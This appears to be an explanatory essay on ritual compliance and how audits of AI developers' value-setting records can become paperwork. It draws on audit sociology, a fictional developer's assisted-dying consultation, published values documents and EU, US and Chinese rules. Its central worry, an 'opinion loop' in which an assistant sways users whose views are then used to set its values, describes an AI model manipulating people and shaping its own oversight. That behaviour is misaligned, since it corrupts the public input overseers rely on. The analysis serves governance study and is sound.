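# Ritual compliance and the auditing of how AI values are set

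## How an AI's values are set, and what the audit society critique says

Ritual compliance means carrying out a required procedure after losing sight of its purpose. For example, a nurse might fill in a falls-risk form for every patient but leave the bed rails as they were, whatever the form shows. Sociologists have described the habit since the 1930s, mostly in government offices, schools, hospitals and companies. It now matters for artificial intelligence because AI developers write down what their systems should value, and some also record where those values came from. In an audit, someone who did not make an organisation's claims checks them against stated criteria. An auditor with good records might be able to establish that an AI system has not shaped the public opinion from which its own values are drawn, but might also end up certifying only that the records are in order.

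### From a written document to a trained system

Value-setting means deciding what an AI system should prefer, refuse and defend, and training it to do so. It usually starts with a values document, the developer's written statement of how its AI should behave. OpenAI calls its document a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. These documents combine broad principles, such as honesty, with narrower guidance, such as how to respond when a user asks for the system's opinion on abortion.

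Writing the document does not itself change the model. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and at that stage it will continue a racist rant as readily as any other text. The developer then trains it to follow the document. In one common method, the model writes two answers to the same question, and a human rater, or a second model given the relevant guidance, picks the better one. An algorithm then adjusts the first model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Developers also train on worked examples of good conduct. One sentence of guidance can lead to thousands of such comparisons, each dependent on somebody's reading of the sentence, so the trained behaviour can unintentionally drift from the text.

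Staff then test the trained model with questions, many of them written to provoke bad behaviour, and score the answers against the document. If the answers don't match it, they retrain the model or decide that the document was wrong. After release, complaints, new laws and embarrassing incidents can prompt further revision, and sometimes the developer also consults members of the public about what the system ought to do. Then the cycle starts again. A provenance record would state who proposed each rule, on what evidence, and who approved it, though developers differ a good deal in how much of this information they keep.

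### The opinion loop

When a company consults thousands of people on how its AI should handle a moral controversy, talking to the AI may already have influenced their views. Consultation otherwise looks like the most innocent item on that list. Asking the public seems to give a company a better claim to its answer than letting its employees decide.

People discuss moral and political questions with an AI assistant, and some adopt a view it puts forward. The developer then consults the public, which includes those people, and trains the next version of the assistant to fit the result. The new version puts forward the same view, now with public backing. After a few rounds, the developer can truthfully report that its AI agrees with public opinion, although the AI supplied part of that opinion. This loop can develop without anyone planning it. A value safeguard is a rule or procedure meant to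 stop an AI from shaping the human values to which developers then align it.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people talked with a chatbot that argued for one candidate in a real election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. These bots were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant, so the results are a poor guide to the drift that everyday use might cause. But they make it hard to dismiss the loop on the ground that people's views on serious matters are too firm for a chatbot to shift.

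### A fictional case

Norwell is a fictional developer whose assistant has many millions of users. Under Norwell's old guidance, the assistant answered questions about assisted dying by setting out the main arguments and declining to take a side. Under the new guidance, it tells users who ask for its view that the case for letting terminally ill adults choose an assisted death is the stronger one. Norwell justifies the change by citing a consultation in which 54% of 5,000 respondents backed it. Norwell's rules also include a value safeguard, which says that nobody may train a change on a contested moral question until staff have consulted the public and a reviewer has confirmed that the assistant did not itself produce the opinion the consultation found.

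Of the 5,000 people, 2,700 were for the change and 2,300 against. If they were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation of the majority. The assistant's influence is a plausible one. Suppose the group would have split evenly without the assistant, with 2,500 opposed. If 1,000 of those opponents use the assistant regularly, and one in five of them changed their minds after discussing the subject with it, 200 people would have switched sides, producing the 2,700 to 2,300 result.

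The consultation report would be the same in both cases. An auditor with only the report could confirm the total, the date and the reviewer's signature, but would learn nothing about the one question the safeguard is meant to settle.

### Power's critique

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of how this kind of checking goes wrong, first in "The Audit Explosion", a 1994 essay for the London think tank Demos, and then at length in the 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Power observed that auditing had grown suddenly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as governments and firms added medical, environmental, teaching, value-for-money and many other audits to the familiar financial audit. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that these demands were in tension with what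 audits could deliver.

Part of the trouble lies in what auditors look at. No outsider can watch everything a hospital or a bank does, so auditors examine the organisation's own arrangements for checking itself, which Power called the control of control. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) quotes a companion paper of 1994, which describes the auditor as inspecting "the auditee's own system for self-monitoring" rather than the auditee's "real time practices". An auditor working this way at Norwell would ask whether a consultation procedure exists, whether the reviewer has written duties, and whether the form is signed. She would probably not read the survey questions, and she would certainly not phone a respondent.

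There is a decent case for working this way, since it is cheap and a good internal control does catch errors. But a reader of the audit report is likely to conclude that Norwell's AI did not shape the vote, when the auditor found only that Norwell has a procedure for considering whether it did. Auditors call this sort of mismatch the expectations gap. Most of the profession treats it as a threat. According to Maltby, Power sees it as a resource too, because auditors can charge fees that match the high expectations, and regulators can point to a high level of assurance that they have not really obtained.

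Power also claims that audits change the work they examine. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019), a later restatement, argues that organisations build control systems and reporting structures in order to be ready for inspection. An activity is auditable if it leaves traces that an auditor can check, whether or not the activity is any good. For example, Norwell could reach a decision on assisted dying through a month of argument among doctors, disabled people, clergy and philosophers, which would leave some inconclusive minutes, or through a survey, which would leave a percentage. A manager who expects an audit will run the survey because a percentage is easier to check.

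The last part of the critique explains why disappointment with audits does so little to slow any of this down. When a company collapses a few months after a clean audit, the usual demand is for stricter audits. Part of the reason is that outsiders can seldom tell whether an audit worked; its success or failure, in the phrase Maltby takes from the 1994 paper, "is never a public fact". If a newspaper discovered that most of Norwell's 5,000 respondents were heavy users of the assistant, the company would most likely respond by adding a second reviewer to check the first reviewer's form.

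### Decoupling and colonisation

Power's book distinguishes two ways in which an audit can fail the organisation it examines, and they run in opposite directions.

In decoupling, the organisation keeps the audit separate from its ordinary work. It sets up a compliance office or a committee to deal with the auditors, and everyone else carries on as before. For example, Norwell might hire two people to run a values assurance office. They might write excellent files that the auditors admire but the engineers who train the assistant never open.

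Colonisation occurs when an organisation fails to keep audit requirements separate from its work, and they take over the work to the point of redefining what counts as good. Norwell's staff would come to believe that a "well-founded" value simply means one with a recorded majority in favour. If an employee objected that the survey question had confused assisted dying with the withdrawal of treatment, colleagues would reply that the figure was above 50%. Staff would gradually stop discussing guidance that nobody can turn into a yes-or-no question, such as how to talk to a frightened person who has just had a terminal diagnosis.

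The difference matters to anyone designing an audit because the remedies conflict. A decoupled developer needs auditors who get closer to the training, but at a colonised developer those auditors and their requests for evidence will make things worse. Power preferred less auditing of this kind and more local forms of checking.

### Formal structure as a source of legitimacy

The idea of decoupling predates Power. It goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan set out to explain why organisations had so much formal structure if it did not govern the work. The standard explanation was that organisations kept acquiring departments, policies and written procedures because these coordinate work. But researchers who observed organisations kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented, and got the job done by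 other means.

Meyer and Rowan argued that adopting the approved structure earns an organisation legitimacy. Societies share beliefs about how a proper organisation looks. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted whatever the evidence about results, though they may well be true. An organisation that adopts the approved structure attracts money and support and is harder to accuse of negligence. No Smoking signs do this for the owner of a building whether or not anyone enforces them. Econometric forecasts help to reassure investors even if no one reads or believes them, and after a failure managers can produce them to show that they proceeded prudently. Norwell could point to its 54% in the same way if the new guidance leads to a scandal.

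A gap opens between an organisation's formal structure and its work because approved rules are general and often fit particular cases badly. Rules also come from different sources and contradict one another. On this account, an organisation that inspected itself closely would only publish a record of its own inconsistency, so it is safer to keep the structure and let the work diverge from it. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague, and avoid collecting data on results. As Meyer and Rowan put it, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Inspections still take place, but they are ceremonial.

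The article argues that outsiders such as accrediting bodies, boards of trustees and government agencies also tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because doing so is more stable than checking them. An auditor of AI values should not assume that whoever commissioned the audit wants to hear about problems.

This is not an accusation of fraud. Meyer and Rowan think that displays of good faith often commit people to making things work behind the scenes, and they decline to judge whether loosely run organisations do worse in the long run. Their article offers propositions, illustrations and suggestions for research, but does not test the theory.

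Two of those illustrations bear closely on AI. One compares a car with a high school graduate. Customers and governments can inspect each car and condemn a bad one, but a graduate is harder to discredit because it is much less clear what a school was supposed to produce. Ceremony should therefore be more common where output is hard to judge. Part of Norwell's change is easy to check, since anyone can ask the assistant about assisted dying a thousand times and count the answers, and a false claim about its behaviour would soon be exposed. It is harder to judge whether the 2,700 supporters reached their view independently, so an auditor should expect ritual there if the theory is right.

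The article's other illustration is also about car makers, who work to shape public opinion about what a desirable car is. According to the article, powerful organisations try to write outside standards as well as conform to them. The opinion loop has the same form, except that an AI, unlike a car, can itself persuade its users what to want.

### Two kinds of gap

By 2012 the usual account of decoupling, in which an organization adopts a good policy but does something different in practice, had come to seem incomplete. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) reviewed the research and distinguished two kinds of decoupling.

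In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy on paper but does something else. This is the original notion of decoupling, which Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) call "classic" in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory*. Norwell would have done this if the team had trained the new behaviour in March, run the consultation in May, and then written up the file as though the public's views had guided the training.

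Means-ends decoupling occurs when an organisation follows its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. In this case, Norwell consults first and trains afterwards. The survey firm is competent, the reviewer reads the report carefully, and everyone signs in the right order. But Norwell recruited the respondents through the assistant's own app, and no step in the procedure could have detected whether the assistant had influenced them, so the procedure gave no protection against that influence even though everyone followed it.

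Bromley and Powell argue that the means-ends gap is now more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. Demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to do what their policies say, but do much less to establish whether the policies work. When organisations monitor activities whose link to their purpose is unclear, Bromley and Powell argue, their internal structures grow more complicated, they are constantly reforming, and resources are diverted from their main goals. Norwell's second reviewer would be a small example of all three effects.

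An auditor therefore needs different evidence for each gap. Dates, training logs and emails can expose a consultation held after the fact. They don't help when the consultation was held properly but the assistant had already changed the participants' opinions, because the records are then accurate. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes a similar point about research on corporate responsibility, urging scholars to study how companies' social and environmental programmes affect society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out.

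Scholars in this line of work use "opacity" to mean the difficulty of seeing what people in a field do, what causes what, and what results. Setting an AI's values is highly opaque in all three respects. The training happens inside a company, no one can tell which comparison produced which behaviour, and there is no unaffected public to compare with the one that has been using the assistant.

### Ritualism

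The term ritualism comes from a different branch of sociology. In his 1938 article "Social Structure and Anomie", Robert Merton sorted people by whether they accept their society's goals and whether they accept its approved means of reaching them. The ritualist has given up on the goals but still follows the approved means scrupulously. One of his examples is the timid clerk who no longer hopes for advancement and never breaks a rule. In a later essay on bureaucracy, Merton described how this happens in offices. Staff learn to value a rule because it is useful, and after enough years they value it for its own sake.

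*Regulating Aged Care* (2007), by John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, applied the idea to regulation in a study of nursing home inspection in Australia, England and the United States. The book defines ritualism as accepting the official means of securing a regulatory goal while losing all focus on the goal. An auditor of AI values would find the same problem in ritual compliance. For example, Norwell's reviewer ticked "influence of assistant considered" on her fortieth form of the quarter, but when asked, she could not say what she had considered.

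Ritualism concerns people's attention, and it can occur without either kind of decoupling, just as decoupling can occur without ritualism. A reviewer may sincerely worry about the opinion loop but have only a useless procedure to follow, which is means-ends decoupling without ritualism. Or she may tick the box absently in a case where the assistant happened to have had no influence, so no harm follows. Gaming, a separate problem, means raising a measured result without improving what it was meant to measure, as when a Norwell manager rewords the survey question until a majority turns up. The manager understands what the consultation is for, while the ritualistic reviewer has forgotten the purpose of her check. That makes her easier to forgive but harder to catch, since she has nothing to hide and will hand over every form.

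### How far to trust the critique

Power's account has been very successful, and Maltby thinks it has been too successful. Her first complaint is about the evidence. Power declines to define audit because he thinks the idea matters more than what any particular auditor does, so anything called an audit can count in favour of his thesis. Maltby's playful examples include a gym's "training audit" and a project in which Scottish schoolchildren audit their snacks. She also points out that safety standards do help to identify electrical goods that electrocute people.

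Her more serious complaint is that Power leaves out the people who would gain if audits worked. Employees and creditors of a failing company could have cut their losses if the auditors had warned them. Charities and trade unions campaign for environmental and social audits, and companies resist them. Both would be odd if the audits were only for show. Even an audit that a company commissions can turn up unwelcome facts, as in 1997, when Ernst & Young reported lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam.

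Power has accepted some of this criticism. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) addresses three weaknesses that critics had found in the book: it was too centred on Britain, it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and it lacked a theory of the mechanism by which audit keeps spreading. Power's later model of the audit trail responds to the third. The second is the most damaging if the critique is used as a forecast, because it means Power tended to choose cases because they showed the outcome to be explained, in this instance audits with bad effects. A designer can learn from such cases how audits go wrong, but not how often, despite the book's sweeping tone.

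Power also concedes in the 2019 article that accounting for a value can give it visibility and practical influence within an organisation that it would otherwise lack, and recasts the familiar pathologies as one side of a trade-off. Norwell's file is thin, but it fits that description. Without it, an outsider could not know that a consultation lay behind the change, or ask who the 5,000 respondents were and how Norwell had found them.

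## What developers record about where an AI's values come from

Norwell's file ties one piece of guidance to one consultation. Real developers publish a great deal about what their systems should value, but they seldom tie a particular rule to its evidence, and they have no agreed form for doing so. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, observe that developers around the world have begun to publish documents on how their models should behave, but that little independent guidance exists for writing them. An auditor therefore has to work with whatever records each company chose to keep or was legally required to keep. None of the European Union, the US federal government or China requires a developer to record who proposed a value, on what evidence, and who approved it.

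### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and reorganised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that under the new text the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Norwell's guidance on assisted dying is the same kind of rule, which raises the question of how far an outsider could trace OpenAI's rule back to its source.

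OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec and a changelog, so anyone can find when a rule changed and compare the old text with the new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, did so for the October rewrite. OpenAI had moved the rule about controlling side effects from root level, which users cannot override, to user level, which they can. The changelog entry Mowshowitz quotes gives no reason for the move. OpenAI also cut back what had once been whole sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and called this deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. A provenance record would name the person who decided that it was and give their argument.

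OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a reason for the rewrite as a whole, which is that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. That is a sensible reason for having broad values, but it doesn't explain why there are five or why OpenAI chose these ones.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives the fullest account of how rules get into the document. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written text, and a broad group from research, safety, legal and other teams approves the final version. Most changes start from public feedback, problems found in testing, a change in company policy, or a new product. OpenAI describes this process in general terms and doesn't trace any particular sentence to one of these origins. It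 adds that much of the writing is "translation" of work done elsewhere in the company, so the decision behind a rule may be recorded in an internal policy paper that outsiders never see.

According to the March account, training sometimes teaches a model behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug and fixes by adjusting either the behaviour or the Spec. Adjusting the Spec can be reasonable, since an unplanned behaviour may turn out to be better than the planned one. But it means that a value can begin as an accident of training and become official policy. This should interest an auditor more than anything else in the account, because the published wording would not show whether a value began that way or came from long debate among staff.

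OpenAI does most of the checking itself. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents its suite of test scenarios for measuring how well models follow the Spec. The suite covers as many of the Spec's assertions as possible, with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved from model to model, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. It also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because the text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. Because these tests compare behaviour with the text, they can't find faults in how the text was produced, and the outside assessors OpenAI began to embed in November 2026 assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If a rule turned out to rest on bad evidence, OpenAI would face criticism and perhaps embarrassment, but it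 has set itself no penalty.

### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. It is written primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes mainly for human readers, and it gives reasons for most of what Anthropic asks of Claude. These reasons are useful to an auditor, but they don't necessarily show where the values came from, because a company can adopt a rule for one reason and write an excellent argument for it on other grounds years later.

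The document's author list includes five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and input from earlier versions of Claude while writing it. Claude also uses the finished document to construct training data, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers, which Anthropic can use to train later versions. An earlier model can therefore influence the document and then help turn it into training data for its successor. This loop is shorter than the opinion loop because it doesn't pass through the public.

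Trying a draft on the kind of model that will be trained on it is a good way to find ambiguous wording. A model's comment may clarify a sentence or change what the sentence asks for, and the credit line describes both in the same three words. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the drafts, the models' comments, and a note of which comments the human authors accepted.

Unusually good evidence from outside Anthropic supports one claim about its constitution, that the company trained a model on the text. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values in late 2025, before Anthropic had published it. The text was not in the instructions that accompany each conversation, so it had evidently come from training, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed this. Because Weiss found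 the evidence in the trained model itself, a compliance office could not have produced it by editing records. The evidence does not show whether the model behaves as the document describes, and Anthropic warns readers to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality.

### Records of asking the public

The clearest example of tracing a model's trained values back to members of the public dates from 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers removed duplicates, merged similar statements, and reworded the popular ones as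 instructions for training. They then trained one model on the result and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions overlapped by about half, and the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test.

A reader could trace a principle in that experiment back to a statement and its votes, with some editing by researchers in between. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it credited the experiment with only one added principle, on respect for the rights of disabled people. That is a small result from 38,000 votes, but Anthropic did identify both the rule and its source.

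OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger attempt to turn public views into changes to a working values document. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A reasoning model also ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, as the study's list of limitations suggests, random rankings would score 50%. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

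OpenAI then turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported those changes. In the other, a model found the patterns, drafted the changes, and tested which ones raised the agreement score. Staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and changes already under way, and adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest. OpenAI also released the participants' responses as a public dataset.

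This is a much better record than a percentage and a signature because it separates what participants said from how OpenAI interpreted it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its team chose the prompts, that the sample was small, and that nobody went back to ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also worries that a process with so many automated parts may lack legitimacy.

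OpenAI does not list the opinion loop among the report's limitations. It rightly asked participants about their use of AI and describes them as varied in this respect, but it reports no comparison between heavy users and people who hardly use it. The company's models were also involved at several points. GPT-4o wrote one of the four answers to each prompt, and a model produced the ranking that defined a disagreement. OpenAI acknowledges that this model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. None of this shows that the models steered the result, but the report does not address the possibility, so an auditor who wanted to rule it out would have to start with the data.

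The loop could be even tighter if a company consulted only its own customers. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. That is an impressive number for market research, but as evidence for what Claude should value, a sample of any size would have the same flaw as Norwell's survey through the app.

### The European Union's documentation duties

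Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation, though many open-source models are exempt. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, as the model behind a chatbot can. The company must give the documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, on request. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models put on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

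Annex XI requires the file to describe the training process, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". That last requirement comes closer to a provenance duty than anything else in the three legal systems. It would let an official reasonably ask Norwell why its assistant takes a side on assisted dying. But Norwell could answer with a well-written paragraph citing the 54%, and the annex would not oblige Norwell to show who had proposed the change or how it had found the respondents. The annex does use the word "provenance", but about training data.

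The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to giving the AI Office a specification for each of their most powerful models. It must list the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, and the topics the model should refuse. It must also include the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer attaches to conversations). The specification therefore gives the regulator a record of the model's intended values, but not of where they came from.

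A written rule also depends on people keeping notes as they make decisions. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary, partly because they work on several projects at once. Staff who kept no notes when they chose a rule will have to reconstruct their reasons when the AI Office asks, and may get them wrong even if they answer honestly.

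### US procurement rules on "unbiased" AI

The American requirement applies only to companies that sell language models to the federal government. Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-26-04, which instructs agencies on how to put these principles into their contracts.

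At a minimum, the vendor supplies an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system (a "card"), guidance for users, and a way for them to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about training, evaluations and added controls. The buying agency checks compliance. If a vendor fails to comply and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

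The word "intentionally" makes this rule odd, because agencies have to establish where a judgment came from. Suppose a federal agency bought Norwell's assistant and found that it favours legalising assisted dying. The transcript would show the moral judgment, but not whether Norwell put it there on purpose. Norwell's values document would settle that, because the guidance is written down. If the leaning had come from the raters who compared answers, the agency would need their instructions and the training history, and the minimum package contains neither. The executive order tells the budget office to let vendors show openness about ideological judgments by disclosing prompts, specifications or evaluations, and to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. There are decent commercial reasons for that restraint, but it leaves agencies to judge a vendor's intentions from documents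 that describe what is in the system.

### China's checks before release

In China, many of an AI's values come directly from regulation. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, requires providers to uphold core socialist values and forbids content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A developer can explain where such a rule came from by citing the article, without needing a survey.

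Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. A national standard lists the risks the assessment must cover and sets the pass marks, but providers compile the test questions themselves. The consequences are heavier than in Europe or America, because a public chatbot cannot lawfully launch without going through this process. Under Article 21, the authorities can also suspend a service if its provider breaks the rules and does not correct the violation.

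People designing audits elsewhere should find Article 8 of the Chinese regulation useful, whatever they think of the values it promotes. When a provider uses human labelling in developing a model, it must write clear and specific rules for the labellers, train them, and check samples of their work. Article 19 lets inspectors demand an explanation of those rules, along with the sources of the training data. Labellers turn policy into thousands of individual judgments, and Western values documents give little detail about how they do this. Chinese inspectors can therefore trace a value from the regulation to the labelling. However, the provider has no duty to trace the origin of values that the state did not supply, such as how its chatbot should comfort a bereaved user.

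The Measures also do not protect against the opinion loop, and were not meant to. When a government tells AI systems what to say about politics and its citizens then discuss politics with those systems, the government is deliberately creating a version of the loop.

### How much developers disclose overall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they reveal about their main models. In the 2025 edition, published that December, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what goes into a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Companies could submit a report on their own disclosures, and the researchers gathered public information on those that did not.

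The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, followed by Writer at 72 and AI21 Labs at 66. Anthropic got 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The drop is partly due to stricter marking, since the researchers made the indicators more demanding, and they also changed the group of companies. IBM's result shows that a high score was still possible. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The lack of usage information matters here because nobody can estimate an assistant's influence on public opinion without knowing who talks to it about what.

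The index measures disclosure about values only roughly. Its original 2023 indicators included whether a developer discloses which behaviours it permits, restricts and prohibits. A company can earn that point by publishing a rule, even if it has no idea where the rule came from. The scorers also assess only what companies disclose and do not check inside the company whether it is true. A low score brings bad publicity, but this evidently did not stop several companies' scores from falling.

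A designer can test each of these records by asking whether a company could produce it without doing what it describes. If so, the record is no evidence against policy-practice decoupling, however detailed it is.

| Record | Who checks it, and what follows from a bad one | Does it trace a value to its source? | Could it exist without the practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Mainly OpenAI; criticism | No. It states values, and its versions date the changes | Yes, but outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with the text |
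| Anthropic's constitution | Mainly Anthropic; criticism | No. It gives reasons and names authors | In principle, but Weiss recovered the text from a trained model |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Readers of the study; criticism | Yes, from votes to principles, within the experiment | Hardly, short of inventing the votes |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study | OpenAI's internal reviewers, and anyone using the released data; criticism | Partly, from rankings to proposals | The rankings, hardly. The claim that they decided a change, yes |
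| EU technical documentation | The AI Office, on request; fines | No. It must give a rationale for key design choices | Yes. Staff can write the rationale afterwards |
| US procurement documents | The buying agency; loss of the contract | No | Yes, for the minimum package |
| Chinese assessment and filing | State regulators; no launch, or suspension | Only for values that the state prescribes | The paperwork, yes. The test answers, only if the system can give them |
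| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Academic researchers; a low public score | No. It counts disclosures | Yes. An untrue disclosure can still score |

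## Judging in advance whether a requirement will become a ritual

A developer that could fake a provenance record may still keep an honest one. Researchers have studied, mostly in sustainability labelling, employment law and corporate responsibility, which requirements organisations carry out in earnest and which they turn into paperwork. Their work suggests questions a designer can ask while drafting a rule.

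Suppose Norwell's board is considering such a draft. The draft would require staff to file a provenance record before training any change on a contested moral question, and would require the reviewer to certify on that record that the assistant had not produced the opinion the consultation found.

### Strict rules in an opaque field

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, explains how a rule like this can fail because its designers tried so hard to prevent cheating. His examples are the voluntary standards behind labels on goods such as coffee, timber and fish.

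His argument starts from opacity, which has several sources. Causes interact; for example, economic, political and historical factors may reinforce one another in keeping a farmer poor. Practices differ from place to place, and a farmer who copies a neighbour may copy the wrong thing. Buyers also can't see how a farm operates, since a banana looks the same whether or not a child picked it. Some farmers therefore break a standard because they don't know how to meet it, while others take the label and the higher price and only pretend to comply.

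Designers respond sensibly to both problems. They replace vague aims with concrete, uniform rules, reward compliance, inspect farms, threaten to withdraw the label, and teach "best practices". Uniform rules also make inspection easier. Wijen expects these measures to lead more farms to do what the standard requires.

The rules that are easiest to enforce make no allowance for circumstances. Many standards ban child labour outright, but small farmers in the Fairtrade scheme said that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and make its children less likely to go to school. A fixed fishing quota can become unsuitable when the fish migrate. The rules may also forbid a farmer from using a better way to reach the standard's goal. Tighter enforcement therefore reduces faking but makes honest compliance more likely to miss the goal, and looser rules have the reverse effect. Wijen thinks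 that no design for a highly opaque field can fully escape this trade-off. The trade-off is much milder where people can easily observe what others do and what results. Strict drug tests, for example, need not make athletics any less fair.

Norwell's board could easily write a requirement that becomes a ritual. To stop staff from faking consultations, it might require at least 5,000 respondents, a standard questionnaire and a clear majority. An auditor could check all three in ten minutes. But the cheapest way to find 5,000 people is through the assistant's own app, so the rule would push staff towards the people the assistant is most likely to have influenced. The rule would also be a silly way to decide how the assistant should discuss blood transfusions with Jehovah's Witnesses, since a random sample of that size might contain only a few dozen of them.

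Wijen's remedies reduce the trade-off but don't remove it. Designers can use simulations or written scenarios to trace a rule's side effects before adopting it, and drop any rule that would undermine its own goal. In a very poor region, this might lead them to limit children's working hours and require employers to provide schooling instead of banning child labor. At Norwell, it would probably reveal the problem with the app.

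Designers can also try to get people to care about the goal, since people who care need fewer rules. They can choose applicants who share the goal and bring them together to compare experiences, as farmers' clubs do. This is hard for a regulator, which cannot turn a developer away for being cynical, and Wijen admits that it would be naive to expect pure opportunists to start caring.

The remaining remedy is to set a few principles for everyone and write variants for different circumstances. Starbucks and Conservation International based a coffee standard on field experiments in developing countries, which revealed local practices that a standard imposed from above would have left out. Norwell could require every record to show how staff ruled out the assistant's influence, but let the method differ between a national survey and a meeting with a small religious minority.

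So far this is theory with illustrations, but a later study gives it some support. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* draws on 81 interviews at four multinationals that faced similar outside pressure to behave responsibly. At a mining company and a water utility, whose programmes largely achieved their aims, staff found out what was happening locally and adapted their practices to suit. Another mining company and a tobacco company concentrated on doing the same thing everywhere, and achieved much less. Four companies are too few to establish a general law, but the comparison suggests a problem for auditors. Outsiders find consistency easier to evaluate than experiments, so an auditor might well have given the tobacco company a better report than the two more successful companies.

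Haack and Schoeneborn, replying to Wijen, object that he has joined two incompatible theories. They see pretending to follow a policy as a way of keeping outsiders' approval, and a policy that doesn't work as a technical problem. To describe that problem as a gap between means and ends, Wijen has to assume that the ends are fixed, but people often work out what they want only when they see what they can do. This point about ends applies to Norwell even if a designer leaves the theoretical dispute unsettled. Its staff might set out to prove that the assistant had no influence on respondents, find that it had a little influence on nearly everyone, and then have to decide how much is too much.

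Their other objection is that Wijen's trade-off ignores change over time. When a company makes a public promise it isn't keeping, critics may hold it to its word and gradually turn an empty policy into a real one. If so, early signs of ritual are a poor reason to abandon a rule, as long as somebody outside the company keeps comparing the promise with the conduct. But in American employment law those outsiders were judges, and many of them stopped looking closely.

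### How courts came to accept symbols

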